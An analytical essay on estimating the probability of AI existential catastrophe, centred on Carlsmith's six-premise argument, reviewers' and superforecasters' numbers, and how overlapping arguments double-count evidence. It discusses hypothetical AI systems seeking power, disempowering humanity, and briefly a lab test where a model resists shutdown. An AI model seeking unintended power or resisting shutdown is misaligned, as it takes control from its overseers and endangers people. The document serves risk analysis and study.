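A language model can answer hundreds of related forecasting questions, which would exhaust a person. Daniel Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), used this to measure how far a model's probabilities contradict one another. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it a bet on each party at 60 cents per dollar of winnings, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. The paper measures inconsistency by the size of such guaranteed profits. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Inconsistency can therefore be a useful warning sign long before the outcomes are known, but removing a model's contradictions wouldn't necessarily improve its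 forecasts. In the election example, the model could fix the contradiction by cutting either party to 40%, and the rules of probability don't determine which change would be more accurate.

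## One case for AI risk, divided several ways

More than thirty people have assigned probabilities to one argument for an AI catastrophe, and a few of them have divided it in more than one way. Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Nearly everyone worked from his list of steps, so we can compare how much people disagree when using the same division with how much one person's estimate changes when the division changes.

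### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion), planning (they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world) and strategic awareness (their model represents fairly accurately what power over people would make possible). Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, because power helps with almost any goal. He asks how likely this is to end in an existential catastrophe by 2070, and judges each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

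| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
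| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects that it would be very hard to build a useful system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. On the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing control of everything. He thinks people might respond effectively after damage on that scale.

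In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the two 40% premises to 56% would be enough to produce that increase, so it may be a smaller change of mind than it sounds.

He had read Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy and Kaufman's reply, and he warns readers about the same dangers. He adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He is also unsure of the 5%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he gave all the premises low values, the total was about 1%, and when he gave them all high values, it was about 40%.

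The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. The second premise, about incentives, looks like the easiest to do without, but dropping it would raise the total only to 6.4%, even if catastrophe were just as likely when the incentives were weak.

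### Three premises instead of six

To see whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith added an appendix that restates the case with three. He assigns 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20% to the dangerous ones disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

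These numbers don't quite fit the longer list. The shorter version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe that the six premises cover and perhaps a few more. Its total should therefore be at least 5.1%. The gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty he admits to, but the longer list gives the higher total here, while the usual complaint is that extra premises lower it.

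This is a weak test, though. Carlsmith says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep all his probabilities consistent. He already knew that his answer was about 5%, so he could hardly judge a shorter list independently.

Nate Soares tried both lists in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He suspected that he hadn't fully escaped the multiple-stage fallacy, and guessed that six premises would give him a lower number. He then gave the six premises off-the-cuff estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

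| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% | 69% |

Going from three premises to six lowered Soares's estimate by a tenth and raised Carlsmith's by about an eighth. Soares's total is more than thirteen times Carlsmith's on either list, so the number of premises explains very little of their disagreement. In the three-premise version, their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.3 on when APS systems will arrive, but by 2.7 on the difficulty of alignment and 4.75 on the last premise.

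Carlsmith had more or less predicted this. When other readers objected to his method, he answered that people who rejected his 5% estimate would probably reject his numbers for the premises too. He doubted that many would object only to multiplying them.

Soares also objects to multiplying the premises' probabilities. A forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on every premise gets about 1.6% from six premises and 12.5% from three. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and worries that it mostly reflects the method. This is weak evidence, because many estimates reached in other ways would also fall in that range, and Carlsmith's own three-premise total is far from 12.5%.

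### Dividing survival instead

In the appendix, Carlsmith also reverses each premise so that it describes something that would prevent the catastrophe. He meant this version for readers who think it sounds more sensible to give any claim a low probability. The three reversed premises have probabilities of 35%, 65% and 80%. Each is 100% minus the probability of the original premise, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe has to come out at about 95%.

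Soares wasn't reassured, because when any one of the reversed premises is enough for humanity to be safe, moderate probabilities will always make survival look likely. He wanted survival divided into steps that must all hold, and offered an example: humanity gets at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is pretty easy (75%), and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these aren't his own numbers, and that the real difficulty is reconciling a list like this with Carlsmith's.

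Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity always survived when all three conditions held, and had a 20% chance otherwise, the probability of survival would be 38% instead of 22.5%. Soares's example therefore leaves out other ways of reaching the outcome, as critics say Carlsmith's list does.

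Carlsmith also thinks some claims do have many parts. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should give that a high probability merely to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. He sees at least two parts in the case for AI catastrophe (AI has to arrive, and everyone has to die as a result) and thinks three is close to the minimum. Nuño Sempere, in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), would also separate the chance that AI causes a big catastrophe from the chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction.

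Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a similar complaint to Soares's. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they feel fairly sure of winning. For AI, that would be a state in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity, perhaps because the major developers have agreed to slow down or because safe systems keep dangerous ones in check. Carlsmith instead frames his premises around avoiding a disaster. This framing shouldn't change the estimate, but Lifland thinks it does, because readers picture one system or group of systems going wrong and forget how many developers there will be.

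Carlsmith's fourth premise is true if *some* deployed systems seek power and do enough damage, so one developer's failure is sufficient, as it was with the Lifeboat Foundation's secret laboratories. A reader who pictures a single typical developer may start with an estimate that is much too low, because the premise can come true in several ways.

Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes would make the question too broad, because it would bring in people misusing AI, futures that are merely mediocre, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems matters, and that the report could perhaps have stressed it more. Lifland accepted that risks from outside AI didn't belong in the report, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to keep humanity safe.

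The 2070 deadline complicates their exchange. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity reaches 2070 without a catastrophe, and that half of those futures are stable while the other half have just been lucky so far. The chance of a "win" by 2070 is then 40%, but the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is still 20%. Lifland's question can help a forecaster notice dangers they have missed, but it can also seem to reveal a higher risk when it has only extended the deadline.

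Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35 to 40%. The difference of five to ten points is between a seventh and a quarter of the larger figure, which covers a broader claim than the one Carlsmith was assessing.

### The same list in different hands

Twelve people, including Soares and Lifland, reviewed the report. Here are the probabilities that Carlsmith and five of the reviewers gave for each premise, in the original order. "Overall" is the probability each person gave for the whole claim, which didn't have to equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

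| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
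| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall figure is more than three million times Thorstad's. Both used the same six premises, so the number of premises can't explain the difference. Thorstad wanted a better argument for the claim that capable systems would seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. If he had given the third and fifth premises 40% each, as Carlsmith did, his overall figure would have been 0.7%.

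Using the same division of the argument could still have pushed all of these people's estimates in the same direction, and comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal it. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened, and he listed the multiple-stage fallacy among the worries in his review. To get from 44% to 65% without counting other paths to catastrophe, he would have to raise his probabilities for the last five premises to an average of about 97%.

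AronT, the LessWrong writer who blames low totals on habits of thought that affect several steps at once, looked for signs of this in the reviewers' numbers. AronT converted each probability to the logarithm of its odds and compared every pair of premises. In 13 of the 15 pairs, reviewers who gave one premise a high number tended to give the other a high number too. Fifteen coin tosses would produce 13 or more heads only 0.4% of the time, but the pairs aren't independent, and AronT advises putting almost no trust in that figure. Including Soares also makes the pattern look stronger. He had answered the three-premise version, so AronT filled in his missing numbers with values of about 97 or 98%, and one person with very high numbers everywhere raises all the correlations.

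Another difficulty is that these correlations are between people. Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 90% each, another gives both 10%, and each considers the two premises independent. The two reviewers' answers are perfectly correlated, but neither reviewer was wrong to multiply the probabilities.

The pattern does matter to someone who isn't sure which reviewer to believe. Suppose Carlsmith gave his own six numbers a 90% chance of being right and Soares's six a 10% chance. If he used those weights to average the two numbers for each premise and then multiplied the averages, he would get 7.3%. But if Soares is right about the early premises, he is probably right about the later ones too. So Carlsmith should multiply within each set first and then take the weighted average of the two products, which gives 11.5%.

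Carlsmith suggested dealing with such links by making the common cause a premise of its own. For Trump's nomination, that premise might have been that Trump was a really effective campaigner. For AI, one of the best candidates Carlsmith could think of was "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky. He sketched a two-premise argument on this basis, in which advanced AI arrives by 2070 and the pessimists at Yudkowsky's institute are right about what happens next. The argument is short, but its second premise contains nearly everything that people disagree about.

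### The superforecasters

The company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Twenty-one of them, ten with AI expertise and eleven without, answered on their own in September 2022. They then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. Everyone could revise their estimates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results.

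| | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these numbers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

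In the last column, the product is 0.2%, while the superforecasters' overall figure is 1%. In September 2022 the gap ran the other way, with the product of the medians about three times the overall median. A product of medians needn't equal the median of the individual products, so neither gap shows whether multiplying biased anyone's estimate.

The estimates for the individual premises are more informative than the overall estimate. By May 2023, the superforecasters thought the first three premises were about twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but that the last three were about a fiftieth as likely to follow (0.5% against 25%). They were more confident than Carlsmith that the dangerous technology would arrive, and also more confident that people would cope with it. Someone who saw only their overall estimate of 1% could easily have guessed that they doubted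 the technology would arrive.

Part of the gap may reflect a disagreement about ethics rather than forecasting. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as substantially an ethical question. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their May 2023 medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own number but didn't move far toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

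The survey also included a question on whether the superforecasters got a significantly different answer by multiplying their probabilities than by judging the whole claim directly. Their published figures allow a rough check. Seventeen of the original 21 gave one usable set of six probabilities and a definite overall figure. For 13, the overall figure is roughly the product of the six, while three gave a higher figure and one gave a lower one. Of the 12 earlier reviewers, nine gave all six probabilities and an overall figure, and only Kokotajlo's is far from the product.

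| | Overall figure close to product | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier reviewers | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the 21 people whose estimates matched the product probably multiplied their six numbers and wrote down the result, without making a separate direct estimate. Their matches are therefore weak evidence that dividing the argument hardly affects people's judgment. Of the five whose estimates differed from the product, four gave higher ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

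Two of the four who went higher also gave numbers that are hard to reconcile. One put the overall probability at 15% after giving the last premise only 10%. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so this person was either counting other kinds of catastrophe or not assuming the earlier premises were true when estimating the last one. The other reported 5% overall, about 700 times the 0.007% obtained by multiplying their probabilities for the premises. Another superforecaster, not included in the table, answered "20% or around 0%".

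### Other dates and other definitions

The superforecasters also gave a more direct estimate of the chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, losing control of such systems will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future potential by 2200. Their median was 6%, six times their overall figure for Carlsmith's argument.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 6% is conditional on the technology having arrived, while the 1% includes the chance that it hasn't. The superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the comparable figure is about 2.4%. That figure also covers the period up to 2200, while the 1% stops at 2070. Someone who thinks a dangerous system might appear in 2065 and take decades to gain control would rightly give a higher number for the later date.

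The definitions differ as well. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of becoming possible by 2070, twice its figure for artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith notes that these estimates can be consistent, because the two thresholds differ, but he isn't sure they differ enough to justify so large a gap. The direct question also doesn't require strong incentives, a trillion dollars of damage or any of the other intermediate steps. Once we allow for all this, dividing the argument may explain little of the sixfold difference.

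Superforecasters have also given low estimates when the argument wasn't divided into steps. In a separate forecasting tournament on existential risks, 88 of them gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while 29 specialists gave 3%. This question was narrower than Carlsmith's in one way, since it counted only futures with fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Still, the result suggests that the six premises don't explain all of the superforecasters' optimism. One participant in that tournament complained that most of them hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. If so, both their direct estimates and their step-by-step ones would be less reliable.

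### Five stages and ten steps

Other writers have drawn up lists of their own. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses five stages:

- developers build superintelligent agents (90%);
- the systems don't turn out aligned by default (30%);
- more deliberate attempts to align them fail too (30%);
- people don't shut the systems down after a near miss (40%);
- the systems are able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

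The total is 2.6%. The second and third stages together ask roughly whether alignment fails, and they imply only a 9% chance that it does. The total depends on how much he changed the third number after supposing that the second stage had gone badly. If systems don't come out aligned by default, that is evidence that alignment is harder than he expected, which should make deliberate attempts look less promising. Raising the third stage from 30% to 60% would bring the total to 5.2%. If he also came to doubt, for the same reason, that people would respond to a near miss, and raised the fourth stage to 60%, the total would be 7.8%.

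He may have already allowed for all this, in which case his 30% is an optimistic judgment about alignment research. We can't tell from the numbers whether he did. Max Harms responded to this estimate in January 2026 with his example of surviving a hundred separate years.

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043, a question that comes before any question about catastrophe. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They divided its arrival into ten steps, whereas Carlsmith had covered the arrival of his APS systems with a single premise.

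| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Industry develops cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
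| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The superforecasters, judging directly, gave artificial general intelligence a 12% chance of arriving by 2043. That is thirty times as high, but their question didn't set such demanding conditions on cost and robots.

The order of the steps matters because success at one step can make a later one more likely. If chip production has already grown massively, the world has probably avoided a ruinous war over Taiwan, where so many of the chips are made. Assuming that the fifth step has succeeded should therefore make someone more confident about the eighth. Better algorithms would help with both robots and running costs, so those steps may also be linked to the first.

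It is too early in late 2026 to settle any of the ten steps, since all of them have until 2043. But none of the five derailments has stopped AI development so far. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the two decades, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the overall estimate only from 0.40% to about 0.47%. Progress on the technical steps could change it more. Someone who was now certain of the first two steps would get 1.7%, and someone who was also certain of the step on running costs would get about 10%. Those three steps account for a factor of 26, so evidence about them would be more useful than further argument over whether ten steps are too many.

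## When one argument is contained in another

A list of ten arguments for an AI catastrophe may give ten reasons to worry, or one reason in ten versions. Anyone who revises an estimate after each argument needs to know how the arguments relate to one another. Four relations matter most:

- Two arguments can be the same argument in different words. "AI will outsmart us, so it will end up in charge" and "control goes to the most intelligent, and that will be AI" differ only in phrasing.
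- One argument can contain another, so that everything the smaller one contributes is already in the larger. The case that AI systems will take over contains the case that they will take over by engineering a virus, at least in one sense of "contains".
- Two arguments can share a premise and differ in the rest. AI has to become very powerful before it can seize control, and also before a dictator can use it to rule the world.
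- Two arguments can be independent, with no premise or evidence in common. A laboratory test in which an AI model resists shutdown and a history of how armies lost control of their own weapons come fairly close.

### Three senses of containment

People can mean three different things when they say that argument B contains argument A.

| Sense | B contains A when |
|---|---|
| By scenarios | every future in which A comes true is also one in which B comes true |
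| By premises | B uses all of A's premises and adds others |
| By evidence | someone who already knows B learns nothing more about the conclusion from A |

One argument can contain another by covering all its scenarios or by including all its premises, and the argument that covers more scenarios can have fewer premises. Every future in which AI takes over with a virus is a future in which AI takes over, so the takeover argument covers all the scenarios of the virus argument. But the virus argument includes every premise of the takeover argument and adds one about viruses, and each added premise narrows the set of futures an argument covers.

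Researchers who study arguments formally usually compare premises to decide whether one argument contains another. Amgoud and David (2018), in *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments*, call one argument a sub-argument of another when its premises are some but not all of the other's. By that definition, an argument whose only premise is p is a sub-argument of one with the premises p and q, although p and q are both true in fewer cases than p is.

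An argument can cover only some of the scenarios that another covers and still add evidence. For example, a discovery that dangerous viruses are easy to engineer concerns only takeover using an engineered virus, yet it should raise the risk estimate of someone who had already thought about takeover in general. Argument A is less likely to add evidence to argument B when all of A's premises are also premises of B. Someone who already accepts all of B's premises as facts learns nothing from hearing some of them again.

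For scenarios, the error from missing the containment is easy to calculate. Suppose that takeover has a probability of 10% and takeover by virus has a probability of 6%. A forecaster who treats them as independent routes gets a combined probability of 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or 15.4%. The correct figure is 10%, because the 10% already includes every takeover by virus. Proving that takeover by virus was impossible would lower the probability of takeover only to about 4.3% (4 of the 94 futures that remain out of 100), whereas proving that takeover in general was impossible would also rule out takeover by virus.

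### Counting evidence once

Double counting can cause much larger errors when it involves evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an argument that triples the odds.

| Times the forecaster counts the argument | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

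People can easily count one idea three times when its wording changes, such as when it appears first as a point about competence, then as a comparison with animals, and then as a prediction that humans will lose control.

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, spent decades on how to add up evidence. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives this rule for two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, about a hypothesis H:

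W(H: E1 and E2) = W(H: E1) + W(H: E2 given E1)

W is the weight of evidence, the logarithm introduced earlier. The second term is the weight E2 has for someone who already knows E1. If E2 only repeats E1, that weight is zero, so learning E2 doesn't change the odds. Good's example is a juror who treats the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt. The reasons for putting the accused on trial will come up during the trial, so the juror would count the same evidence twice.

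Another example, from Good's *Weight of Evidence*, is a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If two perfectly reliable witnesses each report a six from a different throw, the odds quadruple. If both saw the same throw, the odds only double, however vivid the second report is.

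Most arguments about AI partly overlap. An argument that would triple the odds by itself might multiply them by only 1.5 for someone who has already heard a related one. The forecaster in the table would then go from 10% to 25% after the first argument and to 33% after the second, instead of to 50%.

Fitelson, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, draws partly on the philosopher C. S. Peirce to define two pieces of evidence as independent with regard to a hypothesis when each supports it just as strongly whether or not one already has the other. Such evidence can still be correlated. Two people who separately saw whether a traffic light was red will nearly always agree, but if their mistakes are unrelated, each report supports the conclusion as strongly as it would alone.

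### AI Impacts' ten arguments

In 2024 Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart of the research group AI Impacts collected ten arguments about AI risk in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a snapshot of a longer page called *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. Both warn that the arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe. AI Impacts leaves readers to work out which ones do, and the right-hand column below is one attempt to identify them.

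| Argument | In brief | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build very capable systems with the wrong goals, and the systems gain power | Second species, loss of control via inferiority |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours | Competent non-aligned agents |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to systems that decide better than they do | Competent non-aligned agents, loss of control via speed |
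| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to steer them | Loss of control via inferiority |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people bring about a future that others would find terrible | Little |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Little |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how the systems they train work | Competent non-aligned agents |
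| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition leads everyone to an outcome that nobody wants | Loss of control via inferiority |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Nearly all the others |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts give extinction or something similar a probability of 0.4% to 5% | All the others |

The arguments from non-aligned agents, a second species and inferiority all assume that AI will become more capable than humans and that capability brings control. The second species argument covers every scenario in the argument from non-aligned agents, because any future that badly motivated AI systems control is one in which AI dominates humans. But neither argument includes all of the other's premises, since only the argument from non-aligned agents has a premise about the systems' goals and only the second species argument has one about animals.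 The history of humans and animals is mostly a reason to believe that capability brings control, so it adds little for someone who already believes that.

A reader could reasonably classify these arguments differently. Someone who thinks that any superior species will harm weaker ones may see the first two as a single argument. Loss of control via inferiority is also hard to classify because it overlaps with the argument from non-aligned agents. Both cover cases where people hand their decisions to AI agents with bad goals, but only the argument from inferiority covers cases where the software has no goals of its own. The amount of overlap therefore depends on what counts as an agent. The two arguments about losing control also share their last premise almost word for word, so anyone who doubts that a future humans don't control will probably be bad for them should doubt both arguments.

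Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three arguments about capability would triple the odds if a forecaster heard it alone. After the first, however, the other two each multiply the odds by only 1.5. A forecaster who starts at 10% should then end at 43%, but would end at 75% by treating the three arguments as independent.

The large impacts argument is unusual because it both contains the other arguments and is contained in them. It covers all their scenarios, since every other catastrophe on the list would be a large impact. But the other arguments already include its evidence, so a person who has studied how AI might seize power or help to make weapons has little more to learn from the general point that big changes are dangerous.

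Expert opinion has no scenario of its own, and the experts presumably formed their opinions by thinking about arguments like the other nine. A reader who has judged those nine carefully and then adds the experts' opinion is therefore in nearly the same position as Good's juror. The experts' opinion is still evidence if they know things that aren't on the list or have judged the list better than the reader did.

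The arguments from human non-alignment and from non-aligned agents describe scenarios that nearly exclude each other. In the first, AI does what some people want, while in the second, it has goals that suit nobody. Evidence that AI systems are easy to align makes the second scenario less likely and may make the first more likely. If the two scenarios do exclude each other, a forecaster should add their probabilities.

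### Objections that overlap

The objections on the list have the same problem. One objection AI Impacts lists to the argument about competent non-aligned agents is that it seems to apply to corporations as well, so its defenders must explain why corporations haven't ended the world. An objection listed under loss of control via inferiority is that people avoid being overpowered by more competent companies, and could control AI systems in the same way, by tracking which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users. Someone who starts at 50% and thinks the example of corporations divides the odds of catastrophe by three should end at 25%, but would end at 10% if they counted it under both arguments. The second objection adds an explanation of how people keep companies in check, so it may deserve a little extra weight, but hardly another factor of three.

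Three more objections are to the claim that superior ability brings control. The first is that there are many forms of power, and competence may not beat all the others. The second is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. The third is that powerful countries may control weaker ones without wiping them out. The elephants and the countries are largely evidence for the first objection, so a reader who already had such examples in mind when judging it shouldn't lower the estimate of AI risk again for each one. The example of the countries does add a separate point, that humanity might survive being dominated.

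Sometimes one objection, if true, makes another unnecessary. Two objections to the argument about loss of control via speed are that AI may not cause very rapid change and that AI will help people take part in decisions more quickly. If change is slow, people don't need that help. The second objection can reduce the risk only if change is fast, so its probability has to be estimated on that assumption, as with the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues.

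An objection that applies to several arguments also makes them fail together. Suppose two arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound. If those chances are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is sound. If both arguments depend entirely on whether the objection about corporations can be answered, the chance is only 50%.

### Ten leaky buckets

One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it doesn't separate arguments that a catastrophe is possible from arguments that it is likely. Richard Swinburne, the target of Plantinga's dwindling probabilities, drew a similar distinction in the philosophy of religion. He calls an argument a correct C-inductive argument if its premises make the conclusion more probable than it would otherwise be, and a correct P-inductive argument if they make the conclusion more probable than not. An essay on the website Internet Infidels points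 out that the C-inductive claim is modest, since the existence of the universe could count as evidence for God and still leave God's existence improbable.

In *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, the philosophy blogger exapologist (2007) describes Swinburne's cumulative case for God's existence. Swinburne admits that none of the traditional arguments succeeds as a deductive proof, but he thinks that several of them each raise the probability at least a little, and that together they make God's existence slightly more probable than not.

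Antony Flew had already dismissed the idea in *God and Philosophy* (1966). He thought a failed proof was useless even as a pointer to the truth, and that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, there is no reason to think ten will. Swinburne replied that ten leaky buckets can hold water if squashed together so that the holes in each meet solid parts of the next.

Flew is right about arguments that give no support, since multiplying the odds by 1 ten times leaves them unchanged. But an argument can fail as a proof and still be evidence, and the combined weight of several such arguments depends on whether they share the same flaws. We can calculate this with Turing's unit of evidence, the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, so one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26, which Good considered roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. Ten independent arguments worth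 one deciban each would raise a probability from 10% to 53%, while ten versions of the same one-deciban argument would raise it only to 12%.

That calculation is a reason to be wary of long lists of arguments. If a person can barely perceive one deciban, they can easily give that much weight to an argument that deserves none, and ten such mistakes would also take them from 10% to 53%. The problem is worse if whoever made the list looked only for arguments on one side.

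A single piece of weak evidence is also unreliable. Turing found that when the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Good calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it implies that misleading evidence is very common. By this formula, evidence that favours the truth by one deciban on average will favour the wrong answer about 37% of the time. Adding together twenty-five independent pieces of such evidence reduces that to less than 5%, but adding twenty-five rewordings of one piece leaves it at 37%. So Swinburne's method can work very well, but a forecaster has to establish that the arguments are separate before adding them up.

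### When reasons combine

Logicians call premises linked when they support a conclusion only together, and convergent when each supports it separately. Carlsmith's six premises are linked, while the reasons for buying a new computer in the ICAR example are convergent. Verheij's *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* makes the same distinction in a formal system. It treats one argument from a and b together to c as different from two arguments, one from a to c and one from b to c.

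Researchers use the term "accrual" for the way separate arguments strengthen one another. In Verheij's example, a judge decides not to punish John for a robbery because it is his first offence. The judge would decide the same if John had only injured someone, but may well punish him if he has done both.

The philosopher John Pollock denied that arguments accrue. Verheij reports that Pollock imagined a community in which people tend to confirm one another's statements only when those statements are made up. A second witness would then make a statement less credible. Suppose that one person's word gives a statement odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, and that a neighbour confirms 40% of false statements but only 10% of true ones. The neighbour's confirmation divides the odds by four, which lowers the probability to 43%. Verheij answers that this is an exception and that different arguments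 for a conclusion normally make it more plausible. Good's rule covers both cases, because the weight of E2 given E1 can be positive or negative. Pollock's example shows only that more reasons don't always make a case stronger.

Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, adopts that lesson as the first of three principles. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but some runners find them less unpleasant together, and for others the combination is a reason to go. The second principle is that once reasons have been combined, they no longer count individually. The third is that a reason that turns out to be flawed must be dropped before the rest are combined. Prakken (2019), in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+*, later proposed a new model to overcome weaknesses in the existing ones.

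Prakken also deals with cases where one reason contains another. Suppose a witness we know has been reliable in the past makes a statement. The testimony is a reason to believe the statement, and the testimony combined with the witness's record is a better reason. Prakken's system uses only the better reason, because it already includes the other.

Another of his examples is less convincing. One witness saw a suspect in an Amsterdam park at 9:00, and another saw him at the city's Central Station at 10:30. Each sighting implies that he was in Amsterdam that morning. Prakken holds that the two do not accrue for that conclusion, since a valid deduction needs no help from a second one. The deduction is valid, but the sightings are uncertain. If each has a 70% chance of being correct and the witnesses' errors are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one is correct, which is enough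 to show that he was in the city. Similarly, arguments for different AI catastrophes may each be doubtful, but if any of them is right, the general conclusion follows.

Prakken warns that one can't in general calculate the strength of a combination of arguments from the strengths of its parts. Ten arguments can form 1,023 combinations, and in principle each needs its own judgment. A forecaster who has settled on which arguments to include needs only ten judgments, made by taking the arguments in some order and estimating how much each adds to those before it.

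### Discounting near-duplicates

Other researchers have tried to discount repetition with formulas. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) compare three arguments for lowering taxes. The first is that lower taxes will bring better living standards for all, the second is that they will improve quality of life, and the third is that they will bring better healthcare and social justice. They treat the first two arguments as identical. The third is partly new, because better healthcare is already part of better living standards but social justice isn't.

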